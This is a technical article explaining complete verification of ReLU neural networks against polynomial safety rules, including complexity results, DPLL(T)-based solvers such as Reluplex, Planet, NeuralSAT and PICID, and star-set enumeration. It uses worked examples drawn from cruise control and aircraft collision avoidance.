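# Complete Verification of ReLU Networks Against Nonlinear Constraints

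## What does the verifier have to decide, and why is it hard?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that establishes properties of programs by proof instead of by testing. A verifier takes a trained network and a rule, and either proves that no permitted input makes the network break the rule or finds an input that does. Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, whose only nonlinear operation is max(0, x), and most of the rules are linear, meaning they compare weighted sums of the network's inputs and outputs with constants. But rules for machines that move come from physics, so they contain squares and products, and they join many conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Complete verification against nonlinear constraints means always reaching a definite and correct answer for such rules. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe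 Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced Mosaic, an algorithm that does this for polynomial rules.

Testing cannot replace verification, even for tiny networks. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. One computes the larger of its inputs exactly, as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The other has the same layout but different weights. Its outputs are close to the maximum for some inputs, with 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), but its weights give 107.90 for (100, 0), which is almost 8 too high. Testing only the first three inputs would miss this error.

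### Networks and linear regions

A ReLU network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to every entry of the result (the last layer usually leaves ReLU out). Each neuron computes one entry. A neuron is on when the value entering its ReLU is positive, and it outputs that value unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

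An activation pattern specifies which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. When the pattern is fixed, each ReLU acts as either the identity or the constant zero, so the whole network is an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Its boundaries are flat because, within a fixed pattern, each neuron's on/off condition is a linear inequality in the inputs. Exact verification relies on the number of regions being finite, which holds because a network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N patterns.

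### Queries and answers

The verifier receives the negation of the rule as a query, which is a formula over the network's inputs and outputs that describes bad behaviour. A query is built from atoms, which are single equations or inequalities such as x > 1. An atom can be linear or nonlinear, and it can involve only the inputs or also the outputs. A counterexample is an input z for which the query is true when x is the network's output g(z). If a counterexample exists, the query is satisfiable and the network is unsafe; otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable and the network is safe.

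A verifier is sound if it never answers "safe" when a counterexample exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unsafe" is sound. A complete verifier is a sound one that always ends with a definite answer and answers "unsafe" only when a real counterexample exists. These definitions vary between papers. Teuber and colleagues use "sound" as here. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, call an algorithm sound if all its "safe" and "unsafe" answers are correct, and complete if it always terminates. Both sets of definitions agree on which tools are both sound and complete, but soundness alone is a weaker claim as Teuber and colleagues use the term.

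### A rule from physics and a small example

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that approaches an obstacle at speed v and brakes with constant deceleration B stops after v/B seconds and covers v²/(2B) on the way. So a safe gap p must satisfy

p ≥ v²/(2B).

With B = 5 m/s², a car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s and 160 metres from 40 m/s. The boundary is a parabola, so no linear inequality in p and v can match it.

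In the cruise-control case that Teuber and colleagues use as their running example, a network reads the gap p to the car in front and the relative velocity v (negative when the gap is closing) and chooses a relative acceleration a, which it can revise after at most T seconds. Requiring p ≥ v²/(2B) at the present moment is not enough, since the choice of a must leave the car in a state from which it can still brake. After T seconds the gap is p + Tv + T²a/2 and the velocity is v + Ta, so one condition on the choice is

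2B·(p + Tv + T²a/2) > (v + Ta)².

Here the network's output appears inside a square. A further condition, which rules out a collision partway through the interval, holds if −v > Ta, v > 0, or v² < 2ap. Neither condition is needed if the car brakes fully. Even this example, with one car on one straight lane, involves polynomial atoms, products of inputs and outputs, and nested logic.

A smaller example is easier to follow by hand. Take the network

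g(z) = ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 1), for z in [−1, 2].

The graph of g is shaped like a tent. For z up to 0, both neurons are off and g(z) = 0. Between 0 and 1, only ReLU(z) is on and g(z) = z. Above 1, both are on and g(z) = z − 2(z − 1) = 2 − z. Two neurons can in general have four on/off patterns, but here ReLU(z − 1) cannot be on while ReLU(z) is off, because z would have to be both above 1 and at most 0. The network therefore has three linear regions.

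The query, with x = g(z), is

(z ≤ 1 and x > z² + 0.3) or (z > 1 and (x < 0 or x > 1)).

The network is unsafe if its output rises above a certain parabola on the left part of the range, or leaves the interval from 0 to 1 on the right part. The query is unsatisfiable, so the tent is safe. A person can see this quickly. Where x = z, the difference z − z² peaks at 0.25, which is less than 0.3, and the other two pieces contain no violations. The margin of 0.05 is so narrow that a program can get the wrong answer if it replaces the parabola with a few straight lines. Later sections show how a program can still find the right answer.

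### Three sources of difficulty

The most discussed obstacle is the number of activation patterns. Teuber and colleagues verified networks that advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, so its 270 neurons allow up to 2^270 patterns, or about 10^81. Far fewer occur in practice, as in the small tent example, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

The query has a combinatorial explosion of its own, which has nothing to do with the network. Replace each atom with a true/false variable and what remains is the Boolean skeleton. For the tent the atoms are z ≤ 1 (call it A), x > z² + 0.3 (B), x < 0 (C) and x > 1 (D), and since z > 1 is just "not A" the skeleton reads

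(A and B) or (not A and (C or D)).

Four variables have 16 combinations of truth values, and 10 of them make the skeleton true. Some of the 10 are arithmetically impossible, such as those where x is both below 0 and above 1. DPLL(T), the standard search method for such mixtures of logic and arithmetic, is designed to discard these early. The queries in the aircraft study had up to 112 distinct atoms, nested up to nine levels deep, which gives up to 2^112, or about 5 × 10^33, combinations. Most network verifiers do not accept formulas of this kind and require a flatter "normalized" form.

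Polynomial atoms complicate the problem even after a program has fixed one activation pattern and one truth value for every atom. If all atoms are linear, the remaining problem is a list of linear inequalities, and linear programming decides in polynomial time whether they have a common solution. If one of them contains z², linear programming no longer applies. The solution set can have curved boundaries, be nonconvex, and split into separate pieces. In the tent example, the remaining problem is a quadratic in one variable, which the quadratic formula solves. Problems with several inputs and higher powers need more computationally demanding methods for real arithmetic.

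### Linear rules are already NP-complete

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that verification is NP-complete even when the query is just a conjunction of linear constraints on inputs and outputs.

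Their hardness argument turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or negated variables, and the problem is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not q" as 1 − q, and it computes a clause with a single ReLU:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

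The output y for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three literals is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network then adds the y's of all n clauses, and the query requires the sum to equal n. An input satisfies the query exactly when it satisfies the formula, so a fast verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

One gap remains, since a network's inputs are real numbers and nothing so far stops an input from being 0.5. Katz and colleagues added a small gadget meant to force every input close to 0 or 1, and Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that it does not: for a small tolerance ε, the input 2ε slips through. Their replacement is the expression

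ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues mended their own gadget in a later version of the paper.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that "unsafe" answers have short certificates. The original proof used a counterexample as the certificate, to be checked by running it through the network, but gave no bound on how many digits its real-valued entries need. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which records in one bit whether each ReLU is on or off. Once the pattern is known, the rest is a linear program. Their argument therefore also shows that the difficulty lies in the on/off choices and not in the numbers. It follows that verification takes only polynomial time for any class of networks in which the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, however many inputs they have.

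Simplifying the network's shape does not make verification much easier. Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness for networks with a single layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for two-layer networks by a different reduction, from a problem about cutting weighted graphs in two. (The result is stated as coNP-hardness because the paper takes "safe" rather than "unsafe" as the "yes" answer.) *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification stays NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide, provided that they can be deep. These are all worst-case results, so verification can still succeed on particular networks. Katz and colleagues, for example, proved useful properties of networks with 300 ReLUs in the same paper that argued for NP-completeness.

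Allowing "or" and "not" as well as the theorem's conjunctions does not put linear queries in a harder complexity class, because a certificate can list the truth values of the atoms along with the activation pattern. Isac and colleagues give a more concrete reason by building the logic into the network. They add one output per atom, which is nonnegative exactly when the atom holds. For two such outputs y₁ and y₂, the expression −ReLU(−y₁) − ReLU(−y₂) is nonnegative exactly when both are, so a pair of ReLUs implements "and". Negation requires one additional input, a small positive number that turns a strict inequality into a non-strict one. The enlarged network grows only in proportion to the query, and the question becomes whether a single output can be nonnegative.

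For linear rules, Boolean combinations and activation patterns pose in a sense the same difficulty, because both involve a finite number of either/or choices. Polynomial atoms don't reduce to such choices. A ReLU network's output consists of finitely many linear pieces, and no finite number of linear pieces equals z² on an interval.

### Polynomial rules are decidable for some networks

A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. In the mid-twentieth century, Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can determine the truth of any statement about the real numbers written with addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Polynomial rules can be written this way, so verifying a network against them is decidable if the network can be written this way too.

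A ReLU network can. If b is the sum that enters a neuron and f is the neuron's output, then f = ReLU(b) says the same as

(b ≥ 0 and f = b) or (b ≤ 0 and f = 0).

One such clause per neuron, plus the linear equations between layers, describes the network exactly. The same encoding works for any activation function made of finitely many polynomial pieces. Teuber and colleagues use this to prove decidability for the first three classes below. The second class contains the first, and the third contains the second.

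| Class of network | Example of an activation function | Are polynomial rules decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | Yes |
| Piecewise linear | leaky ReLU, max pooling | Yes |
| Piecewise polynomial | x² | Yes |
| Networks with exponentials | sigmoid, tanh | Not known in general |

The sigmoid function is σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ). It needs the exponential function, and Tarski's language has no symbol for that and no way to define it. Whether his result survives the addition of the exponential is a question that he raised himself, and it has been open since the 1950s. "Open" is the right word here, since nobody has proved that verifying sigmoid networks is undecidable. (If one adds the sine function as well, together with the constants π and log 2, the resulting theory is undecidable.)

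Isac and colleagues tie the two questions together. An algorithm for real arithmetic with exponentials would settle sigmoid networks at once, because y = σ(x) means the same as (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ. The opposite direction is more surprising. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(ReLU(x) + 1) = ln x,

so a network that mixes sigmoid, tanh and the less common activation ln(ReLU(x) + 1) can express the logarithm. From the logarithm it gets multiplication, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, and from there everything that Tarski's open question is about. A complete verifier for such mixed networks would answer the open question, even if it accepted only linear rules.

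The abstract of that paper mentions sigmoid and tanh, but the proof of this direction also requires the third activation, and the paper's conclusion lists removing that requirement as future work. Only the easy direction is established for networks with sigmoids alone. *Verisig* (2018) proves decidability for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights, and argues that deeper ones become decidable if every constraint is relaxed by a small fixed amount δ. The relaxed problem no longer gives the exact answer that completeness requires.

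### Why a general solver is not enough

Tarski's theorem suggests a verifier that needs no new ideas: write down the network as a formula, join it to the query and give the result to a general solver for real arithmetic. For the tent, with f₁ and f₂ as the neurons' outputs, the solver would receive the query together with these conditions:

- −1 ≤ z ≤ 2
- (z ≥ 0 and f₁ = z) or (z ≤ 0 and f₁ = 0)
- (z ≥ 1 and f₂ = z − 1) or (z ≤ 1 and f₂ = 0)
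- x = f₁ − 2f₂

In principle this is a complete verifier for every piecewise polynomial network, and for the tent it would do fine.

The difficulty grows quickly with the number of variables. The classical method for polynomial constraints, cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), divides space into finitely many cells. Within each cell, every polynomial in the formula keeps the same sign, so checking one sample point per cell is enough. To find the cells, CAD eliminates the variables one at a time, and each elimination tends to leave more polynomials, of higher degree, than before. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential, on the order of 2^(2^V) for V variables when the degree and other parameters are fixed, so each additional variable squares the bound.

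The direct encoding adds a variable for every neuron. The smaller of the two cruise-control networks that Teuber and colleagues first trained has two inputs and 128 ReLUs, which makes 130 variables. With only two variables, the bound would be 2^(2^2), or 16. With 130, it is 2^(2^130), whose exponent alone has 40 digits. These figures are upper bounds for one method, omit constant factors, and do not rule out a more efficient algorithm. But general-purpose solvers do fail on networks of useful size, as Katz and colleagues reported in 2017.

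Most of those 130 variables are unnecessary, though. Once the activation pattern is fixed, every neuron's value is an affine function of the inputs, and substituting these functions leaves a polynomial problem in two variables, no matter how large the network is. For a network with N ReLUs and I inputs and a query with M atoms, Teuber and colleagues put the worst case of the direct encoding at 2^(M + 2^(N+I)) and that of Mosaic at 2^(M + N + 2^I). Mosaic's worst case is still exponential in N, as expected for an NP-hard problem, but the doubly exponential part depends only on the number of inputs, which is often small in controllers for physical systems. The saving depends on working through the activation patterns and the atoms' truth values case by case before any polynomial reasoning starts.

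## How do SMT-style solvers search through the cases?

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides formulas that mix Boolean logic with a theory such as real arithmetic. Its SAT solver assigns true or false to the atoms without using their meaning. Its theory solver does the arithmetic, but accepts only a list of conditions that must all hold. DPLL(T) is the standard way to combine the two. DPLL stands for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed the underlying Boolean search around 1960, and T stands for the theory.

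### One round of DPLL(T)

The tent query has the atoms z ≤ 1 (A), x > z² + 0.3 (B), x < 0 (C) and x > 1 (D), and its Boolean skeleton is (A and B) or (not A and (C or D)). SAT solvers expect a list of clauses, all of which must hold, where each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. In this form the skeleton becomes two clauses:

- not A or B
- A or C or D

One round of the search then goes as follows.

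1. The SAT solver proposes an assignment. It picks a value for some variable and fills in whatever the clauses force, a step known as unit propagation. If it makes A true, for example, the first clause forces B to be true. Suppose that it makes A false, C true and D true instead, which satisfies both clauses.
2. The theory solver checks the corresponding atoms, z > 1, x < 0 and x > 1. They have no common solution, and it returns the atoms responsible, C and D.
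3. The SAT solver adds the clause "not C or not D" to its list. This is a learned clause.
4. The SAT solver backtracks by withdrawing its value for D. Since C is still true, the new clause forces D to be false, and the search continues from there.

The theory solver examined one combination of truth values, but the learned clause removes three of the 10 combinations that make the skeleton true. Clause learning is useful because a conflict found in one combination rules out every other combination that contains the same conflict.

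The search returns "satisfiable" when a full assignment passes the theory check, and "unsatisfiable" when a conflict occurs and no choice is left to undo. A learned clause rules out only combinations that are arithmetically impossible, so the search never discards a real solution. The number of combinations is finite, so the search must end. DPLL(T) is therefore complete whenever the theory solver gives a definite, correct answer for every list of atoms.

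Practical solvers run the theory check on partial assignments to detect conflicts early. The theory solver can also report that the current atoms force another one (for instance, z ≤ 0 forces z ≤ 1), which is called theory propagation. From time to time, the SAT solver restarts, dropping all its choices but keeping the learned clauses.

### Neuron phases as Boolean variables

A ReLU has two phases, on and off, and each puts its own linear conditions on the incoming sum b and the output f. The SAT solver can treat each ReLU's phase as another true/false variable, and the theory solver receives the linear conditions for the chosen phase. An assignment of a phase to every ReLU is called an activation pattern.

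For the tent, g(z) = ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 1) with z in [−1, 2], the whole search takes four steps.

1. The SAT solver tries neuron 1 off and neuron 2 on. "Neuron 1 off" means z ≤ 0 and "neuron 2 on" means z ≥ 1, so the pair conflicts. The solver learns "neuron 1 on or neuron 2 off".
2. Neuron 1 is still off, so the new clause forces neuron 2 off, and the output x is 0. Since z ≤ 0, atom A is true, which forces B, and B now reads 0 > z² + 0.3. This is impossible. Everything in this step followed from neuron 1 being off, so the solver learns "neuron 1 on".
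3. The solver tries neuron 2 on, which gives z ≥ 1 and x = 2 − z. The output then lies between 0 and 1, so C and D are both false and the second clause forces A. That leaves only z = 1 and x = 1, where B would require 1 > 1.3. The solver learns "neuron 2 off".
4. With neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, z lies between 0 and 1 and x = z. A is true again, so B requires z > z² + 0.3. But z − z² is never more than 0.25. No choice is left to withdraw, and the query is unsatisfiable.

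The clause from step 1 depends only on the network, so it would hold for any query. The other two also depend on this query and on the range of z, so they may not hold if a verifier reuses them with a different query or range.

Steps 2 to 4 all involve B, so this run needs a theory solver that can handle a square. The verifiers in the rest of this section have theory solvers only for linear arithmetic, and they show what the search over phases can achieve when every atom is linear.

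### Splitting a neuron only when repairs fail

The simplest approach is to give the direct encoding of the network to an ordinary SMT solver. Katz and colleagues tried this in 2017 on two aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. They asked eight simple questions of the form "can this output reach the value c?" and allowed four hours per question. The solvers Yices and MathSat answered two questions each, while CVC4 and Z3 answered none. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, answered three in about a second each but, judging from its logs, timed out whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues had written for this purpose, answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

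Reluplex delays splitting for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable, keeps all the equations true, and repairs violated bounds one at a time. Reluplex treats a neuron's b and f as separate variables and lets their values temporarily violate f = max(0, b), then repairs the violation later, much as simplex repairs a bound.

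Suppose we want to know whether the tent's output can reach 0.5. The search can start at z = 0, where b₁ = 0, b₂ = −1 and the output is 0, which is too low. Raising f₁ to 0.5 lifts the output to 0.5, but now f₁ no longer equals ReLU(b₁). Raising b₁ to 0.5 fixes this and moves z to 0.5 and b₂ to −0.5. Since b₂ is still negative, neuron 2 is off and f₂ = 0 is correct, so every condition holds. Reluplex would return z = 0.5 without splitting on either neuron.

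Repairs can also undo each other indefinitely. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each neuron and splits on a neuron after its fifth repair. It also tightens the bounds on each b as it searches. If b cannot be negative in the current branch, the neuron is on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to settle the rest.

Conflict analysis saves further work. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, Reluplex can undo the last three at once without trying their other halves. On the hardest of its multi-network properties, it succeeded for 41 of 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The successful runs used about 1.5 million splits, or some 37,000 per network, whereas a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 possible patterns, about 10^90. They still took 2.7 hours each on average.

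### Relaxing the neurons that are still open

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) gave the SAT solver a larger role. Its tool, Planet, uses a modified version of the SAT solver MiniSat to choose the phases one by one. Before each new choice, it solves a linear program to test whether the phases chosen so far can still lead to a counterexample.

The test needs a linear description of the neurons whose phase is still open. If b lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, Planet replaces f = ReLU(b) with three inequalities:

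f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ u·(b − l)/(u − l).

These constraints describe a triangle that contains the bent graph of the ReLU. The resulting problem, called a relaxation, allows all of the network's behaviors plus some that the network cannot produce. If the relaxation has no solution, the network has no counterexample under those phases, and Planet can discard every activation pattern that extends them. Once all phases are fixed, the relaxation is exact, so any solution is a real counterexample. Planet's algorithm is therefore complete even though it uses approximations during the search.

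For the tent, z lies between −1 and 2, so the third inequality gives f₁ ≤ 2(z + 1)/3 for neuron 1 and f₂ ≤ (z + 1)/3 for neuron 2. The relaxed output ranges from −2/3 to 4/3, while the real output stays between 0 and 1, so the solver cannot use the relaxation to rule out x < 0 or x > 1. But if the solver adds the condition z > 1, both incoming sums are positive, so both neurons must be on. The relaxation then reduces to x = 2 − z, which rules out both violations without splitting on either neuron.

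Planet looks for such inferred phases by passing lower and upper bounds through the network after each choice. This takes time proportional to the size of the network, far less than solving a linear program, so Planet does it first.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) showed that Reluplex and Planet are two versions of one scheme. Both split a problem into subproblems (branching) and use a relaxation to discard those that cannot contain a counterexample (bounding). Planet's relaxation is tighter because its upper bound on f is the sloping line, while Reluplex uses f ≤ u. But Planet has no rule for choosing the most useful neuron to split, whereas Reluplex picks neurons whose ReLU constraints are repeatedly violated.

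Planet also shortens its learned clauses so that each one rules out more activation patterns. A clause that names three neurons rules out one eighth of all patterns, while one that names 40 rules out about one in a trillion. When the linear program has no solution, Planet loosens the condition on each fixed neuron with a slack variable and minimizes a weighted sum of the slacks. Neurons with zero slack did not contribute to this conflict. Planet makes the condition with the largest slack strict again and repeats the procedure until the program again has no solution. The conditions it made strict are then sufficient for the conflict, so the clause names only their neurons.

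With this method Ehlers proved in under two minutes that a digit-recognition network would not classify a particular 3 as a 4 if every pixel away from the border changed by up to 8% in intensity. At 12%, Planet timed out after four hours. In a separate test on 500 problems about vehicle collisions, he added Planet's relaxation to the constraints given to Gurobi, which made Gurobi slightly faster than Planet on most of them. This shows that a good relaxation helps whichever program does the splitting. It doesn't show that Planet's search was useless, because Gurobi is a highly tuned commercial product and Planet used a simpler linear-programming library.

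### Cheaper bounds and more learning

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also combines splitting with bounds on the neurons. It can record a proof of its "safe" answers and divide a hard query among several processors. Marabou 2.0 appeared in 2024.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, argued that SMT-style verifiers such as Reluplex and Planet had given up much of what makes SMT solvers fast, especially clause learning and restarts. They noted that Marabou did not exploit clause learning either. The criticism of Planet goes too far, since learned clauses are central to Ehlers's algorithm.

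Their own tool, NeuralSAT, keeps the full DPLL(T) loop and changes the theory solver. The new solver uses both linear programming and abstraction, which bounds the output by passing a simple shape that contains all possible values through the network, layer by layer. In a small example run, NeuralSAT checks whether the output x₅ of a network with two ReLUs, x₃ and x₄, can be positive.

- With no phases chosen, abstraction gives x₅ ≤ 1, which settles nothing. NeuralSAT tries x₄ off.
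- The bound drops to x₅ ≤ −1, a conflict. NeuralSAT learns "x₄ on".
- With x₄ on, the bound is x₅ ≤ 0.5, which is still inconclusive. But x₃ now has a lower bound of 0.5, so it must be on as well.
- With both phases fixed, the linear program has no solution. The output is never positive.

NeuralSAT made one free choice and inferred everything else. Duong and colleagues found that clause learning and restarts together raised the number of problems solved by 53% on a benchmark of hard problems.

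### Learning clauses from proofs

When a theory solver finds a conflict, the easiest clause to learn negates every choice made so far. This clause is valid, but it is long and so rules out few cases. Planet finds a shorter clause by solving more linear programs. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) derives one from the proof of the conflict.

Their tool combines the SAT solver CaDiCaL with Marabou, which acts as the theory solver. The proofs rely on Farkas' lemma, which implies that if a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution, then some weighted sum of the equations cannot be satisfied within the bounds.

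The first conflict in the tent example is simple enough to do by hand. The sums entering the two neurons are b₁ = z and b₂ = z − 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

b₁ − b₂ − 1 = 0.

"Neuron 1 off" sets b₁ ≤ 0 and "neuron 2 on" sets b₂ ≥ 0. The left side is then at most −1, so it cannot be 0. This proof uses only these two bounds, which come from the SAT solver's choices. Negating those choices gives the clause "neuron 1 on or neuron 2 off". The clause would be the same if the solver had already fixed the phases of 40 other neurons, because the proof would not use them.

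PICID does the same for larger conflicts. It lists the bounds that the proof uses and ignores those from the original query. For each bound that comes from a choice, it adds the negated choice to the clause. The other bounds come from earlier deductions, each with its own proof, and PICID traces them back in the same way until only query bounds and choices remain. In an example from Isac and colleagues, a proof uses six bounds but only one comes from a choice, so the learned clause fixes a neuron's phase.

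They compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. The table shows how many queries each program solved, counting "safe" and "unsafe" answers together. The time limit was 90 minutes for the aircraft and digit queries and 30 minutes for the other two sets.

| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou with proofs | PICID | PICID on 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 180 | 122 | 137 | 155 |
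| Control (CERSYVE) | 20 | 17 | 18 | 20 |
| Text classification (SAFENLP) | 1,080 | 780 | 866 | 895 |
| Digit recognition (MNIST_FC) | 540 | 201 | 234 | 269 |

PICID's speedup is mostly in "safe" answers, which it reached 2.3 to 5 times faster on average. For "unsafe" answers the factor ranged from 0.66 to 2.9, so PICID was sometimes slower, and on the digit benchmark without parallel processing it found 25 counterexamples while Marabou found 36. This fits how clause learning works, since a proof of safety has to exclude every activation pattern and clauses exclude many at a time, while a search for a counterexample can end early if it happens to choose the right branch.

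PICID gives up some speed so that an independent program can check its "safe" answers. In the same study, the faster NeuralSAT solved all 180 aircraft queries because it uses approximation methods whose steps are harder to prove in detail. PICID also handles only ReLU networks and has no built-in support for "or" in the query. Each digit-recognition property is an "or" of nine conditions, so Isac and colleagues had to split it into nine queries.

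### Carrying conflicts over to later queries

Engineers often ask a verifier several questions about the same network, such as whether it tolerates a disturbance of size 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.075. Most verifiers start from scratch each time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) reuses the clauses learned from earlier questions where this is sound.

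Their condition is that the new query must refine the old one, meaning that both concern the same network and that the new query's input set and set of bad outputs each lie inside the old query's. A forbidden combination of phases then stays forbidden, because any counterexample to the new query with that combination would also be one for the old query, and the old run had already shown that no such counterexample exists.

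In the tent example, the search above learned the clause "neuron 2 off" for z between −1 and 2. The clause remains valid if the upper limit on z drops to 1.5, but not if it rises to 3. At z = 3, neuron 2 is on and the output is g(3) = 3 − 2·2 = −1, which violates the rule that the output must not be negative. A verifier that kept the clause would miss this counterexample and answer "safe".

Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou, again using CaDiCaL for the Boolean part. At each node of the search, after Marabou computes the usual bounds, CaDiCaL checks the current phases against the inherited clauses. It either finds a contradiction, which closes the branch, or derives the phases of more ReLUs. They tested the method on three tasks.

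- **Robustness radius.** The task is to find the largest disturbance that leaves a network's classification of an image unchanged. The verifier searches by repeatedly halving an interval, so the radius goes both up and down, and a query may inherit clauses only from queries with a larger radius. Over 1,000 digit images with a fixed time limit, average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds (1.35 times faster), and the number solved rose from 160 to 185.
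- **Input splitting.** When a query times out, the verifier cuts its input region in half and tries each half, which inherits the clauses of the regions it came from. On 491 queries about a spacecraft-docking controller, average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds (1.92 times faster).
- **Explanation.** The task is to find a small set of pixels that is enough to fix a network's classification of a traffic sign. The average set shrank only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels within the time limit, although the smaller sets came sooner.

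The second and third results cover only the cases in which reuse could make a difference. The docking study produced 680 queries, of which 189 needed no splitting, and only 70 of 1,000 traffic-sign images produced conflicts worth reusing. Inherited clauses had an effect only 8.2 times per image in the radius task and 1.7 times per query in the docking task. This may be partly because Elsaleh and colleagues record every phase choice leading up to a conflict, including irrelevant ones. Shorter clauses, like those PICID extracts, would apply more often, but nobody has yet reported results for combining PICID with reuse.

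### Turning "and" and "or" into layers

The search over phases assumes a simple query, usually a conjunction of linear conditions. Ehlers pointed out that this is less of a restriction than it seems, because one can build the logic into the network, as Isac, Zohar and colleagues later did in their complexity argument. Bunel and colleagues spelled out a version with maxima and minima. Each linear condition becomes a score that is positive when the condition holds. An "or" takes the maximum of its scores and an "and" takes the minimum. Both need only one ReLU:

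max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

The second half of the tent query is "z > 1 and (x < 0 or x > 1)". Its score is

min(z − 1, max(−x, x − 1)),

and this part of the query is satisfiable exactly when the score can be positive. The extended network has two more ReLUs for the logic, plus a few to carry z past the earlier layers, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The verifier can then search the phases of the new neurons like any others. The phase of ReLU(a − b) simply records which of two scores is larger.

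This lets one procedure handle any Boolean combination of linear conditions, whereas Reluplex needed separate queries. Each new ReLU adds a case split, so the problem does not get easier, as Bunel and colleagues acknowledge. Joining the 112 atoms of the largest aircraft queries would take at least 111 additional ReLUs, even if every atom were linear.

The construction fails for polynomial atoms because finitely many linear pieces cannot reproduce a parabola. For example, a score for x > z² + 0.3 built from weighted sums and maxima has a boundary made of straight segments, so it misclassifies some points near the curve no matter how many neurons one adds.

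This misjudgment may not matter for a given network, because only the points (z, g(z)) on its graph count, and they may all lie outside the misjudged strip. But the verifier has to determine whether they do, which requires comparing the network with the true curve at some stage.

DPLL(T) can handle a polynomial atom because the SAT solver treats it only as a true/false variable, but the tools above lack a theory solver for lists that contain both a network and a polynomial. Mosaic supplies one by generalizing DPLL(T), so that a verifier for linear rules can do most of the solving.

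## How are the network's linear regions enumerated?

Mosaic collects every linear region that contains a violation of the linear query, and later runs an exact check on each. A linear verifier's "safe" or "unsafe" verdict is not enough because the linear query only approximates the polynomial rule, so the first counterexample may be a false alarm while a real violation lies elsewhere. Some verifiers can list the violating regions directly because they work through the linear regions themselves.

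### Running the network on sets

Geometric path enumeration runs the network on a whole set of inputs at once. It passes the set through one neuron at a time and splits it in two whenever a neuron is on for some points and off for others. Each piece that reaches the output has followed a single path of on/off decisions, which is its activation pattern.

The speed of this method depends on how the program stores the sets. The obvious choice is a list of linear inequalities, which describes a polytope (a shape with flat faces). But nobody knows an efficient way to apply a general affine layer to such a list in high dimensions. In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, avoided the problem with star sets. A star set consists of a vector c, a matrix V and a polytope P, and it contains the points

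x = c + Vα, for all α in P.

At the start, c is zero, V is the identity matrix and P is the input set, so α is simply the network's input. It keeps that meaning in every later layer. P therefore holds the inputs that have followed the current path, and c + Vα gives the neurons' values for those inputs. The program needs three operations:

- **Apply a layer's weights W and constants b.** Replace c with Wc + b and V with WV. P stays the same.
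- **Keep only the points where a neuron's incoming sum has a given sign.** Add one linear inequality in α to P.
- **Switch a neuron off.** Set its entry in c and its row in V to zero.

All three are exact and require little computation. The number of variables also stays small because α has one entry per network input, however wide the layers are.

Before cutting a set, the program checks whether the cut is necessary by using linear programming to find the smallest and largest values of the neuron's incoming sum over P. If both are positive, the neuron is on and nothing changes. If both are negative, the program switches the neuron off. It makes two copies of the set, one for each phase, only when the range includes both signs.

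Tran and colleagues found this more than 70 times faster than an earlier method that stored polytopes directly. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it was about 19 times faster on average than Reluplex. Part of the speedup over Reluplex may come from using several processor cores, which is easy because the pieces don't depend on one another.

### The tent, piece by piece

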